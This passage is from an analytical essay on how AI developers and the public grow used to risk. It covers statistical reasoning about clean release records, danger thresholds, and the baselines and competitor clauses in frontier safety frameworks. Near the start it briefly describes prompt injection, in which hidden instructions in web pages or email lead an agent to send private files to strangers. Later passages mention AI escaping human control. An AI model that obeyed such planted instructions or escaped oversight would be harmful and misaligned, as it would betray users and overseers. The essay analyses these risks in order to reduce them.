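In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay on his blog, Embrace The Red. The essay describes a gradual over-reliance on language model output, especially in agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Rehberger argues that security engineers should treat language model output as untrusted.

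Rehberger's main concern is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email. The model may then follow those instructions instead of the user's. An agent with access to private files could send them to a stranger. Rehberger writes that most of the time nothing goes wrong, so companies become less careful or stop having a person check the agent's actions. In his words, they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

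The programmer Willison (2025) pointed out that there had been no headline-grabbing case of prompt injection causing real economic harm, and asked whether anyone would care about the problem without one.

Rehberger's evidence is mostly vulnerabilities and warnings that AI companies have themselves acknowledged. A summary on daily.dev lists Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among these companies, and the dangers include stolen data and programs that run without the user intending it. This is good evidence that companies sell agents with known weaknesses, but weaker evidence that their standards have slipped. A company might have understood the danger from the start and decided that the product was worth it, which would not be normalization of deviance.

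To show that, Rehberger would need something like the O-ring record: an early rule, a decision to break it, a period without accidents, and then a looser rule justified by citing the earlier success. A company's internal reviews might contain such a sequence. Its product settings might too, if an agent at first asked permission before every command and later versions asked less and less often. But even then, the company could have a good reason for the change, such as a better way of confining the agent to a safe part of the computer.

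The essay also describes a problem that does not depend on capability. A user could grow careless with the same model over six months. Small steps in capability make this worse if the user then trusts a more powerful successor just as much, because it can do more damage when it fails.

### Would AI safety teams behave the same way?

AI developers have some protection that people in these studies lacked. The people who tweeted about the weather weren't responsible for tracking the climate, and those who judged jars of pennies in Gino and Bazerman's experiments spent only a few seconds on each. A safety team has tests, records of past results and time to compare them. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.4 Thinking with two earlier models revealed a decline that people relying on memory alone might have missed.

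Written records protect people against forgetting, but NASA and Thiokol had records too, and their problem was interpreting the numbers. NASA staff and contractors took part in Dillon and Tinsley's first study. Like the students, they rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, so expertise may protect people less than we would hope.

Past success is weaker evidence of safety for a new AI model than it was for a shuttle flight. The basic design of the shuttle's booster joints stayed much the same, so each flight tested something close to what would fly next. A new AI model has new abilities, so a company that extends its comfort with one model to the next is relying on a resemblance that NASA could mostly take for granted. Even with that resemblance, NASA was wrong about what would happen in the cold.

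The speed of change also matters, and rapid progress in AI may be easier to notice. If something changes at a steady rate and people compare it with what they remember from some years ago, the change they perceive is the rate multiplied by the age of that memory. If a region warms by half a degree per decade and its residents compare each winter with one four years earlier, they perceive a rise of 0.2 °C, which ordinary variation easily hides. The best score on Epoch's capability index has recently risen by about 14 points a year, so people using a four-year-old standard would perceive a rise of about 56 points. That is nearly three times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and people would see it without careful measurements.

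This calculation depends on how quickly people's standards adjust to AI, which the weather study cannot establish. In five years, a person has only five mid-Januaries in which to get used to the cold, while someone who uses a chatbot at work might get used to a new model in a week. If familiarity depends on the number of encounters, people's standards could change far faster for AI than for weather. And a reviewer who compares each model only with its predecessor sees a small change each time, even if she remembers earlier models well.

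Researchers could test this directly by giving one group of experienced reviewers the test results for ten successive models and asking for a decision on each. A second group would see the results for only the first and last models and decide on those. If the first group approved the last model more often, despite having more information, that would be much better evidence about AI than experiments with jars of pennies. The researchers would also need to ask both groups how capable and how dangerous they thought the last model was. If both groups gave the same answers but the first still approved the model more often, its reviewers would have noticed the change and become more willing to accept it.

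### The alarm of September 2026

The public has had several years to get used to AI, and its reaction in 2026 is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the boiling-frog story. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. His post had more than 70 million views by the time PBS News Hour covered it. A week later, the Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter that the resignation had propelled AI risk "into the public eye".

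Polls that month found widespread concern. Reuters published *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) on 22 September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from 18–21 September, found that 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of people were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

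But many people were already worried before Coxon resigned. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53 per cent answered somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The difference between that figure and Quinnipiac's 73 per cent does not show a rise, because people can be concerned about something they consider unlikely.

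YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* offers a better comparison. The share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. Both groups had lived through the same advances, so neither a general failure to notice change nor a general rise in awareness fits both trends. Conservatives may have got used to AI, or politics may have shaped how each group interpreted what it saw.

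The change in September was partly in how much attention the danger received. Like the people who looked at the frozen lake, the public responded more to a distinct event, in this case a resignation, than to a gradual rise in capability scores. Yet earlier resignations had not caused such a reaction. Fortune (2026) contrasts Coxon's with those of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, when much of the public saw the turmoil there as an internal company matter. By September 2026, people had other reasons to be unhappy with the industry. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64 per cent said that building data centres quickly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent worried about higher electricity prices.

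The newsletter issue that covered Coxon's resignation also covered the release of GPT-6 Astra, one of the few unusually large steps in capability. So we cannot tell from that month's events whether people had finally recognised a long series of small changes, reacted to one big change, or responded to a dramatic warning from someone inside the industry.

People also kept using the technology. In the October 2025 survey, 85 per cent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. A person can value a chatbot and still fear what its successors might do. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and in Quinnipiac's poll, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Moore and colleagues warn, however, that governments tend to act while public attention is high, so they have little time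 to address a problem that people quickly get used to.

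## What does a run of harmless releases show about the next one?

A long record without disaster is evidence of safety, even though people may also get used to AI for poor reasons. How much the record should reassure someone about the next model depends largely on what they believed about the danger before it began.

### Twenty harmless trials

Medical researchers often have to estimate how common a bad reaction to a new drug could be when no patient has yet had it. The "rule of three" puts the 95 per cent upper bound on the risk per patient at about 3/n if n patients have taken the drug without the reaction. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says that drug regulators rely on this rule and traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

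The rule comes from a short calculation. If each trial has a chance p of causing harm and the trials are independent, the chance that all n are harmless is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5 per cent, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 20 trials the bound is about 14 per cent, close to the 15 per cent that the rule gives. If each of 20 AI releases had carried a 14 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of a clean record would have been about one in twenty.

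The record is much weaker evidence against lower risks. If each release had carried a 5 per cent chance of disaster, all 20 would still have been harmless more than a third of the time. At 1 per cent, all 20 would have been harmless about 82 per cent of the time. Bringing the upper bound down to 1 per cent would take about 300 harmless releases.

A best guess of the risk is lower than the upper bound. A formula that Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century treats every value of p as equally likely at the start, and estimates the chance of harm in the next trial as 1/(n + 2) after n harmless trials. For 20 trials, that is about 4.5 per cent. Researchers can also calculate the upper bound at a different level of confidence, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends for small medical studies. At 99 per cent confidence, the bound for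 20 trials rises to about 21 per cent.

For everyday harms, the record contains far more than 20 trials, because millions of people use each model. If a model answers a million ordinary questions without causing a certain kind of damage, the rate of that damage is probably below three in a million. But hardly any of those users want to build a weapon, so we can learn little from their experience about what would happen if someone did.

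How much a clean record shows also depends on how well people search for harm. When researchers report that a drug caused no serious harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If people would notice only half of the disasters that AI releases cause, the upper bound after 20 apparently harmless releases doubles to about 28 per cent. The record is even weaker evidence if harm takes years to appear or if people count near misses as successes.

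A more basic limitation of the rule of three is that it applies to the next trial only if that trial is like the earlier ones. The essay *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, from the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg might not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The three safe doses were some evidence that another 500 mg dose would be safe, but much weaker evidence about a dose twice as large. Similarly, a run of harmless releases is weaker evidence about a more capable AI model than about another model like the earlier ones.

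### A hidden danger threshold

A simple model can represent this difference. In it, AI becomes able to cause a disaster at some unknown level T on a scale of capability unrelated to Epoch's index. The best AI so far is at level c, and the next release will add d points. F(x) is the probability that someone assigned, before the first release, to T being at or below x.

If a disaster would follow at once when a model reached T, then the absence of one shows that T is above c. The chance that the next step reaches the threshold is then

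[F(c + d) − F(c)] / [1 − F(c)].

The numerator is the original probability that the threshold lies in the range the next step will cover. The denominator is the original probability that the threshold lies anywhere above the present level. Dividing by the denominator accounts for the possibilities that the harmless releases have ruled out.

Here is the risk of a five-point step for people who started with three different beliefs.

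| Belief before the first release | Step from 40 to 45 | Step from 80 to 85 |
|---|---|---|
| T is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 | 8.3% | 25% |
| T follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 100 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| The chance that T is above c is 10/(10 + c) | 9.1% | 5.3% |

Someone with the uniform belief in the first row becomes more worried about each new step. At level 40, the threshold could be anywhere in the remaining 60 points, so the next five-point step has a 1 in 12 chance of crossing it. At level 80, only 20 points remain, so a step of the same size has a 1 in 4 chance.

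Under the exponential belief, the chance that T is above c is e^(−c/100). Each five-point step multiplies that chance by the same number, so the risk of the next step stays the same after each harmless one. A safe record gives someone with this belief no reason to think the next release is more or less risky.

The last row shows a heavy-tailed belief, held by someone who has little idea whether the danger is close or very far away. She gives a 50 per cent chance that the threshold is below 10, a 10 per cent chance that it is above 90 and a 1 per cent chance that it is above 990. Once models have passed 80 safely, she thinks the danger is probably a long way off, so she worries less about the next five points.

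Even with the uniform belief, though, a safe record is partly good news. Before the first release, there was an 85 per cent chance that the threshold was at or below 85. After a safe release at 80, that chance is only 25 per cent, so a model at level 85 looks much safer than it did at the start. Yet the step from 80 to 85 is riskier than the first step from 0 to 5, which carried a 5 per cent risk. Two people can therefore disagree about whether the record is reassuring because one is thinking about the level and the other about the next step.

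*Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* argues that AI must become dangerous at some level of technological advance, as any drug must at some dose, and that the chance of danger rises as the technology advances. But in all three rows the threshold certainly exists and anyone who keeps going will eventually reach it, yet the risk of the next step rises in only one of them. To conclude that the risk is rising, we also need some reason to think that the threshold isn't very far above the current level.

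For some dangers, human skill may set a rough upper limit on how capable a model must be to pose them. Human experts can already break into important computer systems, so a model that matched them in every relevant skill should be able to do so too. It is harder to find a similar limit for a danger that no human has ever posed, such as an AI system that escapes human control.

The result also depends on what counts as an equal step. If each release doubles capability instead of adding five points, the heavy-tailed belief gives a risk of 44 per cent for the step from 40 to 80 and 47 per cent for the step from 80 to 160. The harmless record is then no longer reassuring, even though the belief is the same. The essay's AI example uses larger, tenfold steps, with warnings about models trained with 10^23, then 10^24, then 10^25 computing operations. If AI capability has no natural unit, as Lewis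 argues, people can disagree about whether the latest step was the same size as the last one, and so about what the record shows.

### The same problem in climate policy

Economists have studied this problem with climate thresholds. In *Watch Your Step*, Lemoine and Traeger (2014) simulated a policymaker who knows that warming could cause an abrupt, irreversible change in the climate system, but not at what temperature. The policymaker sets a carbon tax and learns about the threshold by observing how the climate responds in each period.

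In Lemoine and Traeger's model, the policymaker believes the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between the current temperature and some maximum, as Li, Crépin and Lindahl (2024) explain in *The Economics of Tipping Points*, a review of such models. The risk in the next period is therefore the coming rise in temperature divided by the distance left to that maximum. If the maximum were 4 °C of warming, a rise from 1 to 1.2 °C would carry a risk of about 7 per cent, and a rise from 3 to 3.2 °C a risk of 20 per cent. In the simulations, the possibility of tipping lowers the best peak temperature by up to 0.5 °C and raises the best carbon tax more strongly as time passes, even though no tipping has occurred.

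Li and colleagues contrast this with a 2018 model by Gerlagh and Liski, in which a safe record makes the policymaker more relaxed. In that model there are two possibilities. Either the climate can never tip, or it has the same chance λ of tipping in every period. If μ₀ is the initial probability that it can tip, then after t safe periods the probability is

μ₀(1 − λ)^t / [(1 − μ₀) + μ₀(1 − λ)^t].

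The probability that a danger is real falls with every safe period. Suppose someone begins with even odds that the danger is real, and it would strike with a 10 per cent chance in each period. After 20 safe periods, she should think it about 11 per cent likely that the danger is real. But if the chance in each period were 1 per cent, she should still think it 45 per cent likely, because 20 safe periods were likely whether or not the danger was real.

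In Lemoine and Traeger's model, the carbon tax should grow faster than the economy, while in Gerlagh and Liski's it should grow more slowly. The policymakers in both models reason correctly from a record without a disaster, but they choose different policies because they started with different beliefs about how the danger works.

Li and colleagues also distinguish a fixed but unknown threshold from one that varies by chance. With a fixed threshold, a level that was safe once stays safe, and only going further is risky. If the threshold varies, no level is completely safe, because a level that did no harm last year might do harm under worse conditions. AI probably has both kinds of risk. A released model may stay the same while criminals find new uses for it or companies connect it to more important systems. In that case, a year without disaster doesn't guarantee that the next year will be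 safe, even if no developer releases anything new.

### One jump or eight steps

Each small step carries less risk than a large jump, as defenders of gradual release might still argue, but the total risk of getting from one level of capability to another stays the same.

With the uniform belief, suppose models have safely reached 40 and developers want to get to 80. In one jump, the risk of hitting the threshold is 40 out of the remaining 60 points, or 66.7 per cent. In eight steps of five points, the chance of getting through safely is the product

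55/60 × 50/55 × 45/50 × 40/45 × 35/40 × 30/35 × 25/30 × 20/25.

Each denominator after the first cancels the numerator of the fraction before it. This leaves 20/60, a one-in-three chance of safety, so the total risk is again 66.7 per cent. The same cancellation happens with any starting belief and any division into steps. From 40 to 80, the total risk is about 33 per cent under the exponential belief and 44 per cent under the heavy-tailed one.

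The individual risks look far less alarming, running from 8.3 per cent for the first step to 20 per cent for the last. A rule that allowed up to 20 per cent per release would permit the whole series, and a developer could meet a stricter rule by releasing more often. If it moved one point at a time, the first release would carry a risk of less than 2 per cent.

This result assumes that nobody learns or corrects anything between releases. If someone does, small steps can reduce the risk. Suppose that in half of the cases where a step would reach the threshold, the model before it shows a clear warning sign and the developer stops. The total risk from 40 to 80 then falls by half, to 33.3 per cent. A developer that jumps straight to 80 gets no such warning, because it never sees the models in between.

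Small steps can also limit how far past the threshold a model goes. If the threshold is somewhere between 40 and 80, a single jump from 40 to 80 will overshoot it by 20 points on average, while five-point steps will overshoot it by only 2.5. The chance of reaching the threshold is the same, but with small steps the first dangerous model may do much less damage. Small steps help in this way only if people recognise the danger and stop before the next release, and if they can recover from the first disaster.

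Some disasters may be irreparable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), a theoretical paper about systems that learn by trial and error, uses "catastrophe" for any harm of this kind. It points out that nearly all of learning theory assumes that no single mistake does too much harm, and that trial-and-error methods work only if catastrophe is impossible. It suggests letting the system ask a supervisor for help. The developer of a frontier model has no supervisor who has already seen what happens at the next level of capability, though tests in a closed environment could reveal some of the dangers before release.

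Time spent on safety research can also reduce the total risk, whether or not AI advances in small steps. The economist Gan (2026) shows this in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a mathematical model of how fast AI should advance. Gan separates "step hazard", the danger of moving to a stronger AI model, from "state hazard", the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world. Step hazard depends on how far the frontier moves, not how fast. State hazard builds up every month. Going more slowly therefore adds months of state hazard without reducing step hazard, unless researchers use the extra time to make AI safer.

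The numbers in Gan's scenario come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements. The scenario begins with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If a company covers that distance at full speed, in 18 months, the chance of humanity irreversibly losing control is 75 per cent. In one alternative, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the same development path while putting any leftover computing power into more safety research. The risk falls to 8 per cent if safety research is just productive enough for this plan to keep the monthly danger under a set limit without delaying development by more than a year. The steps in capability are the same in both cases, so the reduction comes from the safety research done before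 and during development. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides.

In the main calibration of a related model, from *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the risk is again 75 per cent, and state and step hazard contribute equally. If development took twice as long and the extra time produced no safety knowledge, state hazard would double and the total risk would rise to 87.5 per cent.

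The same calibration shows that a harmless beginning may be weak evidence of later safety. It puts three quarters of the hazard in the second half of the capability scale, which developers moving at full speed would cross in the last three months. Even in a world this dangerous, the first half would pass without catastrophe about 71 per cent of the time. After those 15 harmless months, the risk of catastrophe in the second half would still be 65 per cent.

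### When failed warnings should count

Optimists make a good point when they reply that the threshold model can excuse any number of false alarms. If each harmless release only moves the warning to the next one, no number of harmless releases could show that the warning was wrong. Some people predicted specific harms from specific AI models, and those predictions should count against them if the harms didn't happen.

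A short run of harmless releases is strong evidence against a high estimate of the risk per release, but weak evidence against a low one. Suppose one forecaster gives each release a 30 per cent chance of causing a certain disaster, and another gives it 1 per cent. Someone who trusts them equally at first should, after ten harmless releases, give the first forecaster only about a 3 per cent chance of being right. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* agrees that a forecaster who gives a high probability should lose trust quickly, and illustrates the low-risk case with the war in Ukraine. If one theory says that each new type of Western weapon carries a 2 per cent chance of Russia using a nuclear weapon, and another says there is no chance, three deliveries without a nuclear strike should move even odds only to 48.5 against 51.5.

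Harmless releases can also test ideas about how harm would happen. If someone claimed that any model able to explain a certain laboratory technique would soon lead to an attack, and several widely used models have explained it for years without one, that claim is now less likely to be true. This evidence still applies to a more capable model, because the older models share the ability in question, but it is much weaker evidence about abilities that only the new model has.

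In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) apply the optimist's reasoning to the 2023 open letter that called for a pause on giant AI experiments. They distinguish learning by doing, which comes from scaling up a technology, from learning by waiting, which comes with time. Looking back in June 2026, they think the letter seems premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal about AI's benefits and dangers.

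The second reason is stronger than the first. The passage Koh and Sanguanmoo quote from the letter asks developers to build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive". It doesn't predict that the next models would cause a disaster, so a good outcome can't refute it, just as surviving a risky dose doesn't show the doctor was wrong to advise against it. But if the models released since then taught researchers things they could not have learned by waiting, a pause would have had a real drawback. Koh and Sanguanmoo still favour limiting how quickly companies can scale up AI and adjusting the limit as people learn more.

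Failed predictions can also count as evidence within the threshold model. Suppose a pessimist thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 50, and an optimist thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1,000. Someone who trusts them equally would put the risk of the first five-point step at about 5 per cent. As harmless releases accumulate, she trusts the pessimist less, but her estimate of the risk of the next step still rises, to about 10 per cent at level 45. If models then pass 50 safely, the pessimist's theory is ruled out and her estimate drops to about half a per cent.

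If the pessimist now says the range was really 0 to 100, he needs a better reason than the failure of his first forecast. But this test works only because he named a limit in advance. Someone who said only that each new model might be unsafe, and gave that a low probability, loses very little credibility after 20 harmless releases.

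## What is a new model's risk compared with?

A forecaster who never names a limit can explain away any number of harmless releases. A safety rule whose baseline changes with every release has a similar weakness, because no model ever looks much more dangerous than the baseline.

Suppose a novice has a 2 per cent chance of breaking into a certain kind of company network with the tools of 2021, a 9 per cent chance with a developer's previous model and a 10 per cent chance with its new one. A rival has already released a model that also gives the novice a 10 per cent chance. The new model adds eight percentage points of risk compared with the tools of 2021, one point compared with its predecessor and none compared with the rival's model. All three figures are correct, so the decision to release the model may depend on which comparison the developer's rules require.

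### Baselines that stay put

Developers sometimes compare a model's performance with that of humans, especially when they worry that AI will speed up its own development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a similar threshold for a model that can do the work of any Google team trying to improve AI.

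A standard based on human performance doesn't change when a rival releases a stronger model. But it measures skill better than danger, because a model that only matches one expert could run as thousands of copies at once.

For weapons and hacking, developers more often compare a new model with the technology of a past year. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), a model reaches the middle tier of chemical and biological risk if it gives novices meaningful help beyond what they would get from unlimited use of the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind compares the misuse risk of its models with a world without generative AI. For help with entirely new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing a model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

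These baselines give different results. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so any help it could already give counts as added risk against a 2021 baseline but is already included in a 2023 one.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls all such comparisons "pre-AI" baselines, including those that use 2023-level technology. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper reports that developers do not consistently specify which baseline they use, and recommends that they do.

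Comparing a new model with a fixed baseline shows all the risk that has accumulated since that baseline. If the next model in the example gives the novice an 11 per cent chance, that will be only one percentage point higher than with its predecessor but nine points higher than with the tools of 2021.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sees drawbacks in this approach. A fixed standard could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI, and a standard from 2023 doesn't reflect those changes.

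Fixed baselines also become harder to test against as they get older. A researcher in 2026 can forbid volunteers to use a chatbot during an experiment, but can't take away what they have learned from one. If the volunteers do better without AI than people would have done in 2021, the experiment will underestimate how much risk the model adds compared with 2021.

### The previous model

Comparing a model with its predecessor is much easier, because the developer has both and can run the same tests on them. The developer can also use the comparison to determine whether an earlier safety assessment still holds.

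When Google DeepMind releases a new version of a model, it compares it with the last version it assessed for dangerous capabilities, which may be several releases old. If the new version has "meaningful new capabilities" or performs materially better, and the improvement could undermine the reasons for accepting the model's risk, Google DeepMind assesses its dangerous capabilities again.

Google DeepMind compares each new version with the last one it assessed, so small gains add up. Suppose a gain of five points counts as material and each version improves by two. The third update is then six points better than the last assessed version, which is enough to trigger a full assessment. If Google DeepMind compared each version only with the one just before it, no gain would ever count. The full assessment tests the model against capability thresholds rather than relying on its resemblance to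 an older model.

The same issue arises with the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. METR (2025) based its template for developers' safety frameworks mainly on the Code, and the template has a section on "similarly safe or safer models". It is reasonable not to make a developer repeat every test on a cheaper variant of a model that has already passed. But two models can each be similar to a third without being similar to each other. On Epoch's index, this was true of o1 and o3, which were both similar to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

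A developer could release many models without a full assessment if each one could pass by resembling the last and then serve as the standard for the next. It could release far fewer this way if each model had to be compared with one that had itself passed a full assessment.

### Ten risks of 1 per cent

The Frontier Model Forum calls the gradual build-up of small risks "risk creep". Suppose reviewers approve any release with no more than a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If the risks are independent and every release is at the limit, the chance of at least one disaster in ten releases is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6 per cent. After 50 releases it is 39.5 per cent, even though each release met the limit.

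These small allowed risks add up faster when several developers release models at once. One company that releases a model every month under this rule has an 11.4 per cent chance of causing a disaster within a year. With five such companies, the chance that at least one does so is 45.3 per cent, even though each might consider its own decisions cautious.

The 9.6 per cent figure assumes that the ten models' risks are independent. They may not be, because AI companies use similar methods and their models may share the same hidden flaw. In the extreme case, either all ten models cause a disaster or none does, and the total risk is only 1 per cent. If each model's risk is 1 per cent, the total cannot exceed 10 per cent, so 9.6 per cent is near the top of the possible range. But having more companies also intensifies competition, which could push each of them to take larger risks than it would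 alone.

Percentage increases also compound faster when companies use one another's models as the baseline. If a company releases a model every month, compares it with its own last model and accepts a 1 per cent increase in risk each time, risk grows by about 13 per cent in a year. If five companies each release a model every month, in turn, and compare it with the latest rival model, the baseline moves 60 times a year instead of 12, and risk grows by about 82 per cent.

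Risk doesn't have to grow when the baseline moves. European transport regulators use a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". Williams and colleagues explain that it requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. If every new train is at least as safe as the one it replaces, passengers are no less safe after a hundred replacements. Risk grows in the AI examples because the rules allow a small increase each time.

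Even a rule that allowed no increase in risk would depend on good measurements. If reviewers could detect only increases above 5 per cent, ten successive increases of 4 per cent would go undetected and raise the risk by a total of 48 per cent.

### Rivals as the standard

Safety rules in other industries rarely judge a company's risk against a competitor's. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They see a closer parallel in biosecurity, where one more laboratory working on a virus that many others already study may add relatively little risk. But that research is strictly regulated, and frontier AI mostly is not.

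By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a safety framework. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Amazon may not have had competitors' models in mind, though. It considers whether a model provides help beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools", and gives internet search as its example.

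Meta's version goes furthest. In its framework of February 2025, a model reaches the critical level only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, this definition could exclude two equally dangerous models from different companies from the critical level, because an attacker without access to one could use the other. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

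In less than two years, allowing for competitors' actions went from an emergency exception at one AI company to a normal consideration at several. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency", and only after consulting governments. Anthropic broadened this exception in October 2024. The first frameworks from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no such provision, but Google DeepMind added one in February 2025 and OpenAI did so in April. OpenAI's version soon drew criticism (Fortune, 2025).

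The clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the most detailed of the three.

| Developer | What its 2025 policy allowed | Conditions | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Adjusting its safeguards if a rival released a High or Critical model without comparable ones | Confirm the facts, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival | Framework still in use on 1 September, but OpenAI was rewriting it |
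| Anthropic | Lowering its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent ones | Acknowledge the overall risk, stay more cautious than the rival and urge the US government to act | Clause gone, but rivals' models can still affect decisions |
| Google DeepMind | Adjusting security levels if public models with similar capabilities had weaker security | None in the clause itself | Clause still in place |

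OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival keeps it from becoming the least careful developer, but still lets it weaken its safeguards a long way if the rival is careless. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 99 per cent of dangerous requests and the rival's blocked 80 per cent, OpenAI could keep this promise while blocking only 81 per cent. The share of dangerous requests that got through would then rise from 1 per cent to 19 per cent. The remaining protection is OpenAI's other promise, that the change will not meaningfully increase overall risk.

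### When would weaker safeguards do no harm?

Suppose 1,000 people want an AI model's help with an attack, and each tries only one model. A careful developer's safeguards stop 99 per cent of the people who try its model, while a rival's equally capable model stops 80 per cent. If all 1,000 people know about the rival's model and can easily use it, they all choose it and 200 of them get help. The careful developer could relax its safeguards to stop only 81 per cent without more attackers getting help, because none of them use its model.

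Now suppose only half the attackers go to the rival. If the careful developer keeps its strict safeguards, 5 people get help from its model and 100 from the rival's, for a total of 105. If it relaxes its safeguards to 81 per cent, 95 people get help from its model and the total rises to 195. The rival's model is just as dangerous in both cases, but copying its weaker safeguards now nearly doubles the number of attackers who get help.

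Williams and colleagues doubt that attackers would always switch so easily. Some may not know which model is most dangerous and may choose the best-known one. Others may find the rival's model hard to run, especially if they have to download it and supply their own computers. An attacker might also use two models together because each can do something the other can't. Relaxing the safeguards on a second model would then add danger even if everyone already uses the first.

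The number of accidents a model causes depends on how many people use it. If two chatbots give equally bad health advice, one with ten times as many users will probably harm far more people. Its developer can't defend weak safeguards by pointing out that a less popular chatbot has them too.

The argument is weaker still for models that might escape human control. If one company's model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping and a second company releases an equally risky model, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2 per cent. Google DeepMind's framework partly reflects this difference. It lists rivals' capabilities and safeguards among the factors for judging misuse, but not for judging whether a model's own behaviour could cause severe harm. It includes the security of other models in both cases.

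To compare its model's risk with a rival's, a developer has to know what the rival's model can do and how well its safeguards work. This is hard to determine even for a developer's own model. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections while it was still working out whether the model had passed the capability threshold that required them. Judging a competitor's model is harder still, because rivals may keep some safeguards secret. A company under commercial pressure also has a reason to believe that its own safeguards are better than theirs.

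OpenAI's requirement to "rigorously confirm" the facts could therefore make its clause almost unusable, but a company with a looser standard of confirmation could use it much more often.

### What changed in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the version that took effect on 8 July no longer contains the clause about lowering safeguards. But the comparison with rivals now matters more to the policy as a whole. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says that on its own it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations.

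Anthropic says its earlier policy committed it to reducing its models' absolute risk to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. That description omits an exception that would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards in response to a competitor. The new policy is more open about how much depends on competitors, but it also drops the general commitment.

Anthropic promises to publish a report every three to six months on the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. If it finds that industry-wide AI risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with other developers, it must explain how the comparison affected its decision and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

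These rules make it harder for anyone at Anthropic to overlook the total risk, but they don't set a level at which the company must stop. Like the self-torturer who knows how painful the highest settings are, Anthropic could report a high absolute risk and still decide that its next model adds too little to justify stopping.

Google DeepMind lists version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, as the latest. There it writes that the marginal risk of releasing its own model is "likely low" if similarly capable models have few safeguards. In September 2025, it had dropped a broader statement that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar rules.

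OpenAI's position is less settled. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later it still used the framework to rate GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*).

The rules for accepting risk in OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework make no exception for cases where rivals have weak safeguards. But OpenAI wrote that framework to meet legal requirements, and when publishing it, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

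The law may also allow some comparisons with rivals. Williams and colleagues think the EU's Code of Practice lets developers compare their protection against theft with that of models whose weights are public. A thief gains little by stealing a model if an equally capable one is free to download. They find it less clear whether developers may make the same comparison for safeguards against misuse or accidents.

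### Why compare at all?

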